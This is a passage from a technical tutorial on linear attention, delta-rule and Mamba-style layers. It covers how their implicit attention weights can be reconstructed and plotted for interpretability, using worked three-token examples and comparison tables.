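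A better approximation is unlikely to remove the difficulty entirely. In *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm whose running time grows as a power of n below two can approximate softmax attention on every input with a useful guarantee. For values between 0 and 1, a useful guarantee means an error below 1/2, since answering 1/2 everywhere already achieves 1/2. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard it is to decide whether a logical formula can be true. It converts the search for the closest pair between two sets of vectors into an attention problem, so a fast approximation of attention would make that search implausibly fast. The result holds even if the algorithm can process the stored keys and values in advance.

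The theorem applies only to vectors whose length grows at least like log n and whose entries grow at least like √log n. Below that boundary, fast and almost exact algorithms exist. The theorem also doesn't establish how well an approximation works on typical model inputs. Linear attention avoids the problem by computing a different function from softmax attention.

### Feature map, normaliser and running state

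Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, start from attention with any non-negative similarity function in place of the exponential:

yᵢ = Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ)

They then choose a similarity that does factor, sim(q, k) = φ(q) · φ(k). Every term in both sums now contains φ(qᵢ), which can move outside:

yᵢ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀS / φ(qᵢ)ᵀZ, with S = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ and Z = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)

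Here φ is the *feature map*, S is the *state* and the vector Z is the *normaliser*. Dividing by φ(qᵢ)ᵀZ makes the weights in a row sum to one, as in softmax attention. With C features, the amount of computation is proportional to n·C·d_v, so using more features reduces the saving. For example, a similarity of (q · k)² requires about d² features, so it saves computation only for texts longer than about d² tokens.

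In their experiments, Katharopoulos and colleagues used a feature map that replaces each entry x with x + 1 if x is positive and with exp(x) otherwise. Its outputs are always positive, so the weights are positive too. Raw dot products can be negative, and a row of them can add up to zero, which would make dividing by the sum impossible.

A model that reads from left to right needs one more change. The tutorial *Linear Attention Fundamentals* points out that the blocking rule prevents the reordering even when there is no softmax. The rule sets the upper half of the grid to zero, and the result is no longer a plain product of a query matrix and a key matrix. The remedy is to let the sums grow with the text:

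Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ and Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)

Each position reads the sums as they stand when the layer reaches it. This makes the layer a recurrent network whose memory is a matrix. With the feature map above, the three-token example runs like this:

| Token read | φ(key) | Value | State S | Normaliser Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | [[2, 0], [1, 0]] | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | (3, 3) |
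| 3 | (2, 0.37) | (2, 2) | [[6, 5], [1.74, 2.74]] | (5, 3.37) |

The third query, (1, 2), becomes (2, 3). Multiplying it by S gives (17.2, 18.2), multiplying it by Z gives 20.1, and the output is (0.86, 0.91).

The layer hasn't computed any weights, but we can calculate them from the formula. The products of (2, 3) with the three transformed keys are 7, 8 and 5.1, and dividing by their sum, 20.1, gives weights of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. These are much more even than the softmax weights of 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. *FLatten Transformer* (Han, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difference in an image classifier. The softmax maps were sharp on foreground objects, while linear attention spread its weight so evenly that its output was close to a plain average of all the values.

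Some models leave out Z because the division can be numerically unstable. *Linear Attention Fundamentals* reports that using the raw queries and keys, without a feature map, also appears to work. The first calculation in this section, with the output (−1, 0), is an example.

Processing tokens one at a time is slow on hardware built for large matrix products, so training code usually works in chunks. Within a chunk, it multiplies queries by keys as softmax attention does, and it uses the state for everything before the chunk. It therefore computes some scores, in small squares along the diagonal of the grid. With Huang's chunks of 256 tokens, a text of 8,192 tokens has 32 such squares, which cover about 3% of the grid.

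The code produces the same output whether it uses chunks, a running state or the full grid. Huang compared the running state with an explicitly computed grid for 64 tokens, and the results differed by at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

### What the state cannot give back

Since the weights follow from the queries and keys, anyone who saves both during a run can recompute the map afterwards:

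αᵢⱼ = φ(qᵢ) · φ(kⱼ) / φ(qᵢ)ᵀZᵢ

Computing the full map again takes n² dot products, but a single row takes only one per token read. The result gives the weights the layer effectively applied, exact up to rounding, even though the layer never computed them explicitly.

The keys and values can't be recovered from the state KᵀV alone. In the raw-score example, KᵀV was [[3, 2], [−2, −1]]. A text of two tokens with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values (3, 2) and (−2, −1) has the same KᵀV. Every query would get the same output from both texts, so the state doesn't even determine how many tokens the layer has read. A normaliser adds some information, but S and Z are both sums, so reordering the key-value pairs leaves them unchanged. In the numerical case above, the state has 16,384 entries, while the keys and values that went into it have 16.4 million.

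Saving the normaliser after every token would let us recover the transformed keys, because Zᵢ − Zᵢ₋₁ = φ(kᵢ). But this takes as much memory as saving the keys. It also works only if the layer just adds to its state, whereas layers that use the delta rule, such as Gated DeltaNet, also remove part of what they stored.

Reordering the product makes it harder to check a claim about what the layer aggregates. A softmax layer has to keep its keys and values anyway, but a linear layer can discard them immediately. Anyone who wants an attention map from a linear layer must either arrange to record them before the run or run the model again.

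### Columns of K as template maps

Reading the grid row by row is one way to describe what a linear layer does. *Efficient Attention* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed another, which is to read K by its columns. Each column has one number for each position in the input, so it can serve as a map over the whole input that isn't tied to any one reading position. One such *template map* might cover the people in a photograph, and another might cover the background. Each template map combines the values into one *context vector*, and each position's query gives the proportions in which that position mixes the context vectors.

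In the example, the templates are the columns of K, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1). Weighting the value vectors by the first template and summing gives (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2), and doing the same with the second gives (0, 1) − (2, 2) = (−2, −1). These sums are the rows of KᵀV. Weighting them by the third token's query, (1, 2), gives 1×(3, 2) + 2×(−2, −1) = (−1, 0). Combining the templates with the same weights gives 1×(1, 0, 1) + 2×(0, 1, −1) = (1, 2, −1), which is the third token's row of scores.

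Two months earlier, Chen and colleagues had described a nearly identical procedure as gathering features and then distributing them. Before that, *Efficient Attention using a Fixed-Size Memory Representation* (Britz, Guan and Luong, 2017) had presented a translation system that prepared a fixed number of summaries of the source sentence while reading it. It translated about as well as a system with ordinary attention and ran 20% faster.

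When a layer computes KᵀV first, it multiplies the value vectors by the entries of K. Unlike a reconstructed row, a template map, which pictures a column of K, therefore shows numbers the layer actually uses in its computation.

However, the choice of templates is partly arbitrary. If we replace the first template in the example with the sum of both, (1, 1, 0), keep the second, and change the query from (1, 2) to (1, 1), the row of scores is still (1, 2, −1) and the output is still (−1, 0). In plain linear attention, a change to the queries can undo any invertible mixture of the key entries in this way. A template that seems to stand for people may therefore be one of many equivalent choices that all give the same reconstructed row. A feature map that treats each entry separately removes most of this freedom.

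Every row of a linear map is a mixture of the same few templates, so without a blocking rule the map's rank can't exceed the number of features. Han and colleagues examined one layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier that reads 196 patches with 64 entries per key. The softmax map had the full rank of 196. When they replaced softmax with linear attention, the rank fell to 54 and many rows were nearly alike.

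In *Quasi Linear Kernel Attention with Infinite Capacity*, Rux, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026) proved a version of this for attention maps in which each position attends only to itself. A softmax head whose keys have at least two entries can approximate such a map arbitrarily closely for an input of any length, but a linear head with L features can't do so for more than L tokens.

Han and colleagues repaired their classifier with a sharper feature map and a small convolution that passes each patch the values of its neighbours. ImageNet accuracy rose from 70.5% to 74.1%, above the softmax version's 72.2%. But the convolution also carries information between positions, and a map reconstructed from the queries and keys alone would not show this.

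### One softmax replaced by two

Shen and colleagues showed that their method is equivalent to one common form of attention and claimed that it comes close to another. The first form uses no softmax and divides the scores by n. Dividing Q and K by √n each has the same effect:

(Q/√n)((Kᵀ/√n)V) = (QKᵀ/n)V

This equality is exact, and in the example both sides give (−1/3, 0) for the third token.

For the second form, softmax attention, their method applies one softmax to each row of Q and another to each column of K, then computes KᵀV before multiplying by Q. They grant that this is not the same as one softmax over the scores but call it "a close approximation", arguing that each row of the implied map still sums to one. That is true, because each template now sums to one and each query mixes the templates in proportions that sum to one. But it doesn't show that the approximation is close,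 since the rows of a map that gives every token the same weight, whatever the scores, also sum to one.

The example makes a direct comparison possible. The lower two rows use a query ten times as long, (10, 20).

| Query | Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | One softmax over the scores | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 | (0.33, 0.78) |
| (1, 2) | Separate softmaxes | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.18 | (0.65, 0.89) |
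| (10, 20) | One softmax over the scores | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | (0.00, 1.00) |
| (10, 20) | Separate softmaxes | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | (0.42, 0.85) |

With the short query, the third token's weight is about five times too large. With the long query, softmax attention puts almost all its weight on the second token, while the variant can only select the second template. The variant can't give the second token a weight above 0.67 for any query, because neither template does.

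The limit, which softmax attention does not have, tightens as the input grows. Each template spreads a total weight of one over all positions, so 64 templates have a total weight of 64. In an image with 56 × 80 = 4,480 positions, the weight a position gives itself can therefore average at most 1.4%.

Shen and colleagues support the approximation with the accuracy of an object detector. They inserted either their module or a softmax module at the same places in the network and found that the detection scores never differed by more than 0.2 points. With five modules, the scores were 40.6 for theirs and 40.7 for softmax. But the detector already scored 39.4 without any attention, which left little room for a difference to show. In another test, their softmax and scaling variants both scored 40.2, even though the scaling variant isn't an approximation of softmax. Matching scores therefore show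 that the detector works equally well with either module, but not that the modules gather the same things.

Later comparisons gave mixed results. In DeiT-Tiny, an image classifier that combines patches mostly through attention, Han and colleagues measured 70.2% accuracy with the separate softmaxes and 72.2% with ordinary softmax. In Swin-Tiny, another image classifier, the figures were 81.0% and 81.3%. *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (Ligensa, Pauls and colleagues, 2026) estimated forest height from satellite images and got its lowest error with the separate softmaxes, while exact softmax attention took more than twice as long to train. Since the separate softmaxes had a lower error than exact softmax attention, their success there can't come from approximating it closely.

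There is also evidence that the row sum is not the critical property. Mongaras and Larson trained language models with about 300 million parameters, keeping the exponential but replacing the division by the row total with a plain rescaling of the output vector. The rows no longer summed to one, yet the training loss precisely matched that of ordinary softmax. Their models handled text rather than images, but the result suggests that softmax attention depends more on the exponential, which is also lost when softmax is removed, than on the rows summing to one.

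Applying separate softmaxes to queries and keys is therefore best understood as linear attention in its own right, with slightly different feature maps for the two. A map from such a layer shows what that layer mixed, but it is poor evidence of what a softmax layer in the same place would have mixed.

### Softmax-free attention that still needs the grid

Removing softmax doesn't by itself make attention linear. Some designs replace it with a simpler function of each score, such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, or the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Neither needs the row total, so each weight depends on only one query and one key. But the layer still has to compute every score before it can apply the function.

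Mongaras and Larson stress that it matters whether the function acts on the queries and keys separately or on their product. In the example, ReLU turns the scores 1, 2 and −1 into the weights 1, 2 and 0, and the output is (1, 2). Applying ReLU to the vectors first changes the third key from (1, −1) to (1, 0), so the weights become 1, 2 and 1, and the output is (3, 4). This second version is linear attention, and multiplying the keys and values first also gives (3, 4). The first version can't be reordered this way because, for vectors with two or more entries, neither ReLU nor the sigmoid of a dot product has a finite feature map, just as the exponential has none.

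A ReLU or sigmoid layer of this kind thus has an attention map in the full sense, made up of the weights that multiply its values. A model described as "softmax-free" may or may not have maps to inspect. A layer can also have a map even if the software never stores the whole grid of weights. FlashAttention, a widely used implementation of exact softmax attention, computes every weight but works in small tiles and never keeps the full grid.

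Attention can also avoid the grid without a finite feature map. Rux and colleagues compare a query and a key entry by entry, using a similarity that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the two numbers move apart, and sum the results. After sorting the keys by each entry, their method needs only running totals, so its computation grows only slightly faster than n. It becomes faster than FlashAttention at about 20,000 tokens. Its maps are not subject to the rank limit of linear attention, but the sorted lists grow with the text, so it has no fixed-size state.

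| Type of attention | Where the function acts | Computes every weight | Fixed-size state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Rows of scores | Yes | No |
| ReLU or sigmoid of the scores | Single scores | Yes | No |
| Linear | Queries and keys separately | No | Yes |
| Sorting method of Rux and colleagues | Pairs of matching entries | No | No |

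## What a query–key score means without softmax

A linear layer with no feature map and no division puts nothing between the score and the sum. *Dual DeltaNet* (2026) writes out what such a layer computes:

yᵢ = Σⱼ (kⱼ · qᵢ) vⱼ

Without softmax, the query–key score is itself the attention weight, so a grid of scores supports a claim about what the model aggregates as exactly as a softmax map does. These weights can be negative or exceed one, though, and they need not sum to a fixed total. But in most of the linear attention layers that current hybrid models use, the raw score is not the weight, and recovering the weight takes some algebra.

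### Negative weights and arbitrary scale

In the three-token example, plain linear attention gives these contributions:

| Token | Value | Score = weight | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2.00 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | −1 | (−2, −2) | 2.83 |

Softmax gave the third token a weight of only 0.04. Without softmax, the same token makes the largest contribution, because the layer subtracts its long value vector from the sum. A heat map with a colour scale from 0 to 1 hides this by leaving the third cell blank, as if the token contributed nothing. It also colours the first two cells equally dark, although their scores differ. A scale with white at zero and a different colour on each side avoids both errors.

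Removing softmax also removes its geometric limits on the output. Here the output, (−1, 0), lies outside the triangle formed by the three values, and a weight of 1 no longer means that the head nearly copied a value.

A negative weight doesn't show that the head suppresses a token. If we reverse the signs of a plain linear head's query matrix and output matrix, the layer computes the same output, but every weight in the map changes sign. Making the queries ten times longer and the output matrix ten times smaller also leaves the output unchanged, but every weight grows tenfold. Within one head, the map still shows which weights share a sign and how large they are relative to each other. To compare two heads, we need the contributions after the output matrix.

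### Dividing by a sum near zero

Dividing each row by its sum would fix the scale. In the example the sum is 2, so the weights become 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The trouble starts when positive and negative scores nearly cancel, as they do if the third key is slightly different:

| Third key | Scores | Sum | Weights after division | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1, 2, −1 | 2 | 0.5, 1, −0.5 | (−0.5, 0) |
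| (1, −1.95) | 1, 2, −2.9 | 0.1 | 10, 20, −29 | (−48, −38) |
| (1, −2.05) | 1, 2, −3.1 | −0.1 | −10, −20, 31 | (52, 42) |

All three sets of weights sum to one. But the last two rows differ only by 0.1 in one entry of one key, and this difference flips the sign of every weight and moves the output to the opposite side.

This instability leads some models to leave out the division. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists a compromise, mLSTM, which divides by the sum only when the sum is greater than 1. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes a typical DeltaNet layer, which instead rescales the heads' joined output after reading the state. This rescaling multiplies all of a position's weights by the same positive factor, so cells within a row remain comparable, but a dark cell in one row and a pale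 cell in another may represent contributions of equal size.

### Why positive weights come out flat

A positive feature map keeps the sum away from zero, and its weights are proportions again, but they are flat. With the feature map of Katharopoulos and colleagues, the weights in the example were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The largest was only 1.6 times the smallest, compared with 20 times under softmax.

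Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Magnitude Neglect in Linear Attention*, trace much of this flatness to the length of the query. We can write φ(q) as a length times a direction. The length then multiplies every score in the row and also their sum, so the division removes it:

‖φ(q)‖ (u · φ(kⱼ)) / ‖φ(q)‖ (u · Σₘ φ(kₘ)) = (u · φ(kⱼ)) / (u · Σₘ φ(kₘ))

where u is the direction. In softmax attention, by contrast, the length controls how sharp the row is. If one token has p times the weight of another, a query a times as long in the same direction raises the ratio to pᵃ. In the example, the second token has about 2.7 times the weight of the first. With a query ten times as long, it has about 22,000 times the weight.

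The same longer query, (10, 20), changes the linear weights only to 0.34, 0.42 and 0.24. They change because this feature map slightly alters the query's direction as well as its length. With ReLU as the feature map, they would stay the same.

Fan and colleagues tested the explanation on DeiT-Tiny. When they divided each query by its length before the softmax, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.0%, close to linear attention's 69.8%, and the attention maps became smooth like those of linear attention. The change in the maps is better evidence than the drop in accuracy, because two models can lose similar amounts of accuracy for different reasons.

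Some softmax models also give up this control by applying QK-Norm, which fixes the lengths of queries and keys to keep scores from growing too large. According to *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026), this removes the query's signal of how selectively a token reads and the key's signal of how strongly other tokens consider it.

*Norm×Direction* (2025) points out that in linear attention with division, only the query's length cancels. Doubling the length of a token's transformed key doubles its score with every query. A dark column in the attention map may therefore come from a long key rather than a good match with any particular query.

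### Different queries with the same row

If the query's length cancels, a head can't distinguish a long query from a short one in the same direction. *Bridging the Divide* (Han, Pu and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general result about whether attention is *injective*, that is, whether different queries always give different rows of weights.

Softmax attention is injective if the keys vary enough. Two queries p and q produce the same softmax weights only when (p − q) · kⱼ is the same for every token j. The proposition assumes that no nonzero vector has the same dot product with every key, so p and q can give the same weights only if they are equal. The three keys in the example satisfy this assumption. The assumption can hold only if a row covers at least d + 1 tokens, where d is the number of entries in a key. In a model that reads from left to right with 128-entry keys, the first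 128 rows are too short, so different queries can give identical softmax weights there.

Linear attention with division is not injective for any continuous feature map that returns as many numbers as it takes in. The weights depend only on the direction of φ(q), and a direction has one fewer degree of freedom than a query, so some different queries must get the same weights. Without a feature map, even opposite queries get the same weights. In the example, the query (−1, −2) has scores of −1, −2 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives 0.5, 1 and −0.5, the same weights as for (1, 2).

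The limit on the size of the feature map matters because adding a constant entry, φ(x) = (1, x), makes the row injective under the same condition on the keys as softmax. The scores become 1 + q · k, the first two terms of the series for exp(q · k). In the example, the weights would be 0.4, 0.6 and 0. But the query (10, 20) gives scores of 11, 21 and −9 before division by their sum, so negative weights are still possible.

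Han and colleagues ran DeiT-Tiny on the ImageNet validation images and counted how often different queries got nearly identical attention rows. This happened in almost no images with softmax, but many images had more than 32 cases with linear attention. Two identical rows in a linear map therefore don't show that the two positions had the same query.

They also replaced the division with a subtraction. Their method, InLine, takes each score, subtracts the average score of the row and adds 1/n. The rows still sum to one, but a longer query now spreads the weights further apart. They trained Swin-Tiny with both kinds of normalisation:

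| Feature map | Accuracy with division | Accuracy with subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Linear step, then ReLU | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| Leaky ReLU (allows negative numbers) | 1.5% | 79.8% |
| None | 0.2% | 80.2% |

Han and colleagues attribute the two failures to extreme confusion between queries. Sums near zero could also have made training fail. Subtraction removes both possible causes, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

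A second experiment deliberately made softmax attention confuse queries. Applying ReLU to each query and then fixing its length lowered DeiT-Tiny's accuracy from 72.2% to 70.6%. This discards more information than fixing the length alone, as Fan and colleagues did, yet their model lost more accuracy. A half-point gap between such runs means little unless the two training set-ups differed.

The repair makes the attention map harder to read because weights can be negative. With InLine and no feature map, the example's weights are 0.67, 1.67 and −1.33, which sum to one but are not proportions. Fan and colleagues' repair, MALA, gives each token its ordinary linear weight plus its score minus the row's average. It can also produce negative weights, and in the example it gives 0.65, 1.70 and −1.34. Fan and colleagues report that no negative weights appeared in their image experiments.

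### What a small number of features rules out

When every position reads every other, a linear map's rank can't exceed the number of features. The three-token example has only two features, so no query can single out any token. For example, to give weight only to token 2, a query would need a dot product of zero with both (1, 0) and (1, −1), and only (0, 0) satisfies that. Softmax attention can isolate token 2 almost perfectly with the query (10, 20).

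With a causal mask, which stops each position from reading later ones, the full map can have full rank because each position can give itself a nonzero weight. The number of features still limits the rank of any block in which positions after a given point read those before it, because the later positions can access the earlier tokens only through the state at that point. With 128 features, every row in such a block is a mixture of the same 128 patterns, even if there are tens of thousands of rows. The same argument applies to layers with decay or the delta rule.

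Plain linear attention keeps only the first-power term of the exponential series. A feature map with d outputs can change which d patterns the rows combine, but it can't add the higher-power terms.

*Integral DeltaNet* (2026) gives an example in which the attention map looks right but the output is wrong. A layer stores "No" under a first key and "Yes" under a second and a third. All the keys have length 1, and the first is the sum of the other two. If a query repeats the second key, plain linear attention gives the three tokens weights of ½, 1 and −½. The correct token has twice the absolute weight of either of the others. But the third token's negative weight cancels half of the "Yes" vector, so the output is half of the "No" vector plus half of the "Yes" vector. The "No" vector is longer, so the answer is "No". The answer is also "No" when the query repeats the first or third key.

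No update rule can fully repair this. The output is a linear function of the query, so the result for the first key is always the sum of the results for the other two. If both of those favour "Yes", the first must too. With suitable settings, the delta rule gets two of the three right. Softmax attention could get all three right if the query vectors are long enough, because each key matches itself best. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, call this kind of overlap interference and describe the newer linear layers as attempts to reduce it. The tests on known answers address how many items a state can hold in practice.

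### Decay

The state in plain linear attention only grows. Mamba-2 multiplies the old state by a number gᵢ between 0 and 1 before each addition, and computes that number from the current token:

Sᵢ = gᵢSᵢ₋₁ + kᵢvᵢᵀ

A token written at position j has therefore faded at every later step by the time position i reads it. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, expand the recurrence and obtain the weight

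αᵢⱼ = (gⱼ₊₁ gⱼ₊₂ … gᵢ)(kⱼ · qᵢ)

If every g is 0.5, the weights in the three-token example change from 1, 2 and −1 to 0.25, 1 and −1. The third token now ties with the second in absolute weight, although the scores have not changed. A map of raw scores would overstate the weights of older tokens by a factor that grows with distance.

The original Mamba works on one channel at a time, a channel being a single entry of the token vectors. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived its weights by unrolling the recurrence. For input numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, the layer computes

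hᵢ = Āᵢhᵢ₋₁ + B̄ᵢxᵢ and yᵢ = Cᵢhᵢ

where h is a state vector that starts at zero, and Ā, B̄ and C depend on the input. The first steps are

h₁ = B̄₁x₁

h₂ = Ā₂B̄₁x₁ + B̄₂x₂

Each further step multiplies the older terms by one more Ā, and Cᵢ reads the result. The number that multiplies xⱼ in the output at position i is therefore

αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ (Āᵢ … Āⱼ₊₁) B̄ⱼ

C acts as the query, B̄ as the key and x as the value. Ā is diagonal, so each entry of the state decays at its own rate. There is no softmax, so the weights can be negative.

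Mamba also has far more maps than a transformer of similar size. A small vision version has 384 channels per layer, each with its own map, while DeiT-Tiny has three heads per layer. One of Ali and colleagues' explanation methods averages the maps over the channels. Positive and negative weights for the same token can cancel in that average, so a cell may be pale even when individual channels contribute strongly.

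In Mamba, the same number controls how strongly a token writes and how much of the old state fades. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) calls this complementary gating. A token that writes strongly also lowers the weights of all earlier tokens, so a pale area to the left of a dark column may not reflect how well those tokens matched the query.

### The delta rule

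Decay fades everything in the state alike, whereas the delta rule removes something specific. When a token arrives, DeltaNet looks up what the state returns for the token's key, removes some or all of it, and writes the new value in its place:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + βᵢkᵢ(vᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁ᵀkᵢ)ᵀ = (I − βᵢkᵢkᵢᵀ)Sᵢ₋₁ + βᵢkᵢvᵢᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and βᵢ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each write changes the stored value. DeltaNet scales queries and keys to length 1, so when βᵢ = 1, the new value fully replaces the old one under that key.

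To find a token's weight, we follow its value through the later updates. Token j enters the state as βⱼkⱼvⱼᵀ. Every later token m multiplies this term by (I − βₘkₘkₘᵀ), and at position i the query reads what is left:

αᵢⱼ = βⱼ kⱼᵀ (I − βⱼ₊₁kⱼ₊₁kⱼ₊₁ᵀ) … (I − βᵢkᵢkᵢᵀ) qᵢ

Yang, Wang and colleagues present this grid in the DeltaNet paper and suggest it could be useful for interpretability. Their formula for a single entry leaves out βⱼ, but their matrix version includes it. Without βⱼ, tokens that barely wrote to the state would look as important as tokens that wrote at full strength.

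Suppose a text first gives a door code and later gives a new one, and both tokens produce the same key k of length 1. A later part of the text asks for the code, with a query equal to k. If β = 1 and nothing else affects the state, the two layers behave quite differently:

| | Weight of the old code | Weight of the new code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 1 | |
| Plain linear attention | 1 | 1 | v₁ + v₂ |
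| Delta rule | 0 | 1 | v₂ |

The delta rule gives the old code a weight of kᵀ(I − kkᵀ)k = 1 − 1 = 0. A map of raw scores would show the head drawing equally on both codes, although it has discarded the old one. Swapping the two tokens would leave plain linear attention's output unchanged but make the delta rule return the other code. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for rows of a table, whose order is arbitrary.

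The raw score can also miss a token that does contribute. Let the first key be (1, 0), the second (0.6, 0.8) and the query (0, 1), with β = 1. The first token's score is 0, but its weight is

0 − (k₁ · k₂)(k₂ · q) = −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48

The two keys overlap, so when the second token arrived, the state already returned 0.6v₁ for its key. The layer therefore wrote the difference, v₂ − 0.6v₁, under that key. The query's score with the second key is 0.8, so it retrieves 0.8 times that difference from it, which is 0.8v₂ − 0.48v₁.

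Yang, Wang and colleagues call the corrected vector a "pseudo" value. The output is exactly the sum of the pseudo-values, each multiplied by its raw score, so a grid of raw scores correctly shows how the layer combines them. The grid's columns don't stand for single tokens, though, because every pseudo-value may contain parts of all the earlier values.

Even in the effective map, a token can have influence that its own column doesn't show. If the second message in the door-code example only cancels the old code and has a value of zero, its contribution is zero, but without it the layer would return v₁. The map shows this effect as a low weight for the first token. *DeltaTrace* (2026), an attribution method for such models, accounts for this influence by tracing effects back through each memory update to the keys and gates as well as the values.

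### Computing one row backwards

Yang, Wang and colleagues avoid computing the full delta-rule grid in training because their matrix formula requires an inverse, whose cost grows with the cube of the text's length. A single row is much cheaper. Start with r = qᵢ and go back through the text from position i. At each token m, record the weight βₘ(kₘ · r), then replace r with

r − βₘ(kₘ · r)kₘ

and move to the token before. The vector r is what remains of the query once we remove the parts that later tokens have overwritten. Each step takes two operations on short vectors, so the cost of a row grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, provided that someone has saved the queries, keys and values of β.

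In the three-token example, with all vectors scaled to length 1 and β = 1, the procedure gives:

| Token | r on arrival | Raw score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0.45, 0.89) | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 2 | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 1 | (0.67, 0) | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The second token's raw score is twice the first's, but their actual weights are equal because the third token's key overlaps with both of their keys, and its update changed what the state returns for each.

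### The gated variants

DeltaNet can correct one association at a time but can't clear its state quickly. Gated DeltaNet, the layer in Qwen3.5 and the Ai2 hybrids, therefore combines the delta rule with Mamba-2's decay. *SWGDN* (2026) explains that the layer first decays the state and then computes the correction from the decayed state. Since the decay is a single number per head and step, it multiplies the delta-rule weight by gⱼ₊₁ … gᵢ. In the door-code example, the old code still has a weight of zero, and the new code's weight shrinks with distance.

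Kimi Delta Attention, from 2025, replaces the single decay number with one for each entry of the key. These numbers form a diagonal matrix Dₘ, and the weight becomes

αᵢⱼ = βⱼ kⱼᵀ Dⱼ₊₁(I − βⱼ₊₁kⱼ₊₁kⱼ₊₁ᵀ) … Dᵢ(I − βᵢkᵢkᵢᵀ) qᵢ

We can no longer move the decay to the front, because decaying entries at different rates changes the direction of what remains. The order of the factors matters, so anyone copying the formula from a paper should check whether it uses the state or its transpose.

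In both layers, β controls how much to erase and how much to write. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) separates the two with an erase gate b, which has one number for each key entry, and a write gate w, which has one for each value entry. A token's value then enters the state as w ⊙ v, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gate may write the first entry of a token's value at full strength and the second hardly at all, so a token no longer has a single weight, and a complete map would need a separate grid for each value entry. Alternatively, one can plot a single grid and treat w ⊙ v as the value.

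Other variants change different parts of the formula. Mamba-3 has no delta rule, but it writes each value twice, at the token's own step and again at the next, so each weight is a sum of two terms. DeltaProduct applies several delta-rule factors per token. Some versions of DeltaNet let β go up to 2. In the door-code example, a second write with β = 2 would give the old code a weight of −1 and the new one a weight of 2, although both raw scores are 1.

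### What surrounds the state

All these weights apply to the vectors that enter the recurrence, which are not quite the token vectors. In the typical DeltaNet layer, a short convolution first mixes each token's query, key and value with those of the few tokens before it, so a column in the effective map represents a small neighbourhood of tokens. After reading the output from the state, many layers multiply it by a gate and rescale it.

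Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, include these parts for Mamba, Mamba-2 and several related models. They write each part as a matrix and multiply the matrices together. For Mamba, this gives

H = W′ α̂ Z M

where M is the convolution, Z the activation that follows it, α̂ the map from the recurrence and W′ the gate. The product Hx equals the layer's output for that input, apart from linear steps that don't mix tokens. However, W′, α̂ and Z themselves depend on the input, so H doesn't predict what happens when a token changes. The gate also differs between channels and can be negative, in which case it reverses the sign of a whole row of that channel's map.

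### Which quantity to plot

The backward procedure works for every layer below if we change the step that updates r. The procedure starts from the query, or from Cᵢ in Mamba. In plain linear attention, r never changes, so the raw query–key score is enough.

| Layer type | Weight to plot for token j | Change to r after passing token m | Colour scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | exp(score), divided by the row total | Not needed | 0 to 1 |
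| Linear, positive φ with division | φ(kⱼ) · φ(qᵢ), divided by the row total | Not needed | 0 to 1 |
| Plain linear | kⱼ · r | None | Centred on zero |
| Mamba (one map per channel) | B̄ⱼ · r | Āₘr | Centred on zero |
| Mamba-2 | kⱼ · r | gₘr | Centred on zero |
| DeltaNet | βⱼ(kⱼ · r) | r − βₘ(kₘ · r)kₘ | Centred on zero |
| Gated DeltaNet | βⱼ(kⱼ · r) | gₘ[r − βₘ(kₘ · r)kₘ] | Centred on zero |
| Kimi Delta Attention | βⱼ(kⱼ · r) | Dₘ[r − βₘ(kₘ · r)kₘ] | Centred on zero |
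| Gated DeltaNet-2 | kⱼ · r, as the weight of wⱼ ⊙ vⱼ | Dₘ[r − (kₘ · r)(bₘ ⊙ kₘ)] | Centred on zero |

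## Patterns observed in trained softmax models

In a softmax layer, it is clear which weight to plot, so researchers could start by studying what trained heads do. Two studies from 2019 examined whether heads in language models follow the grammar of a sentence.

### Heads that follow grammar

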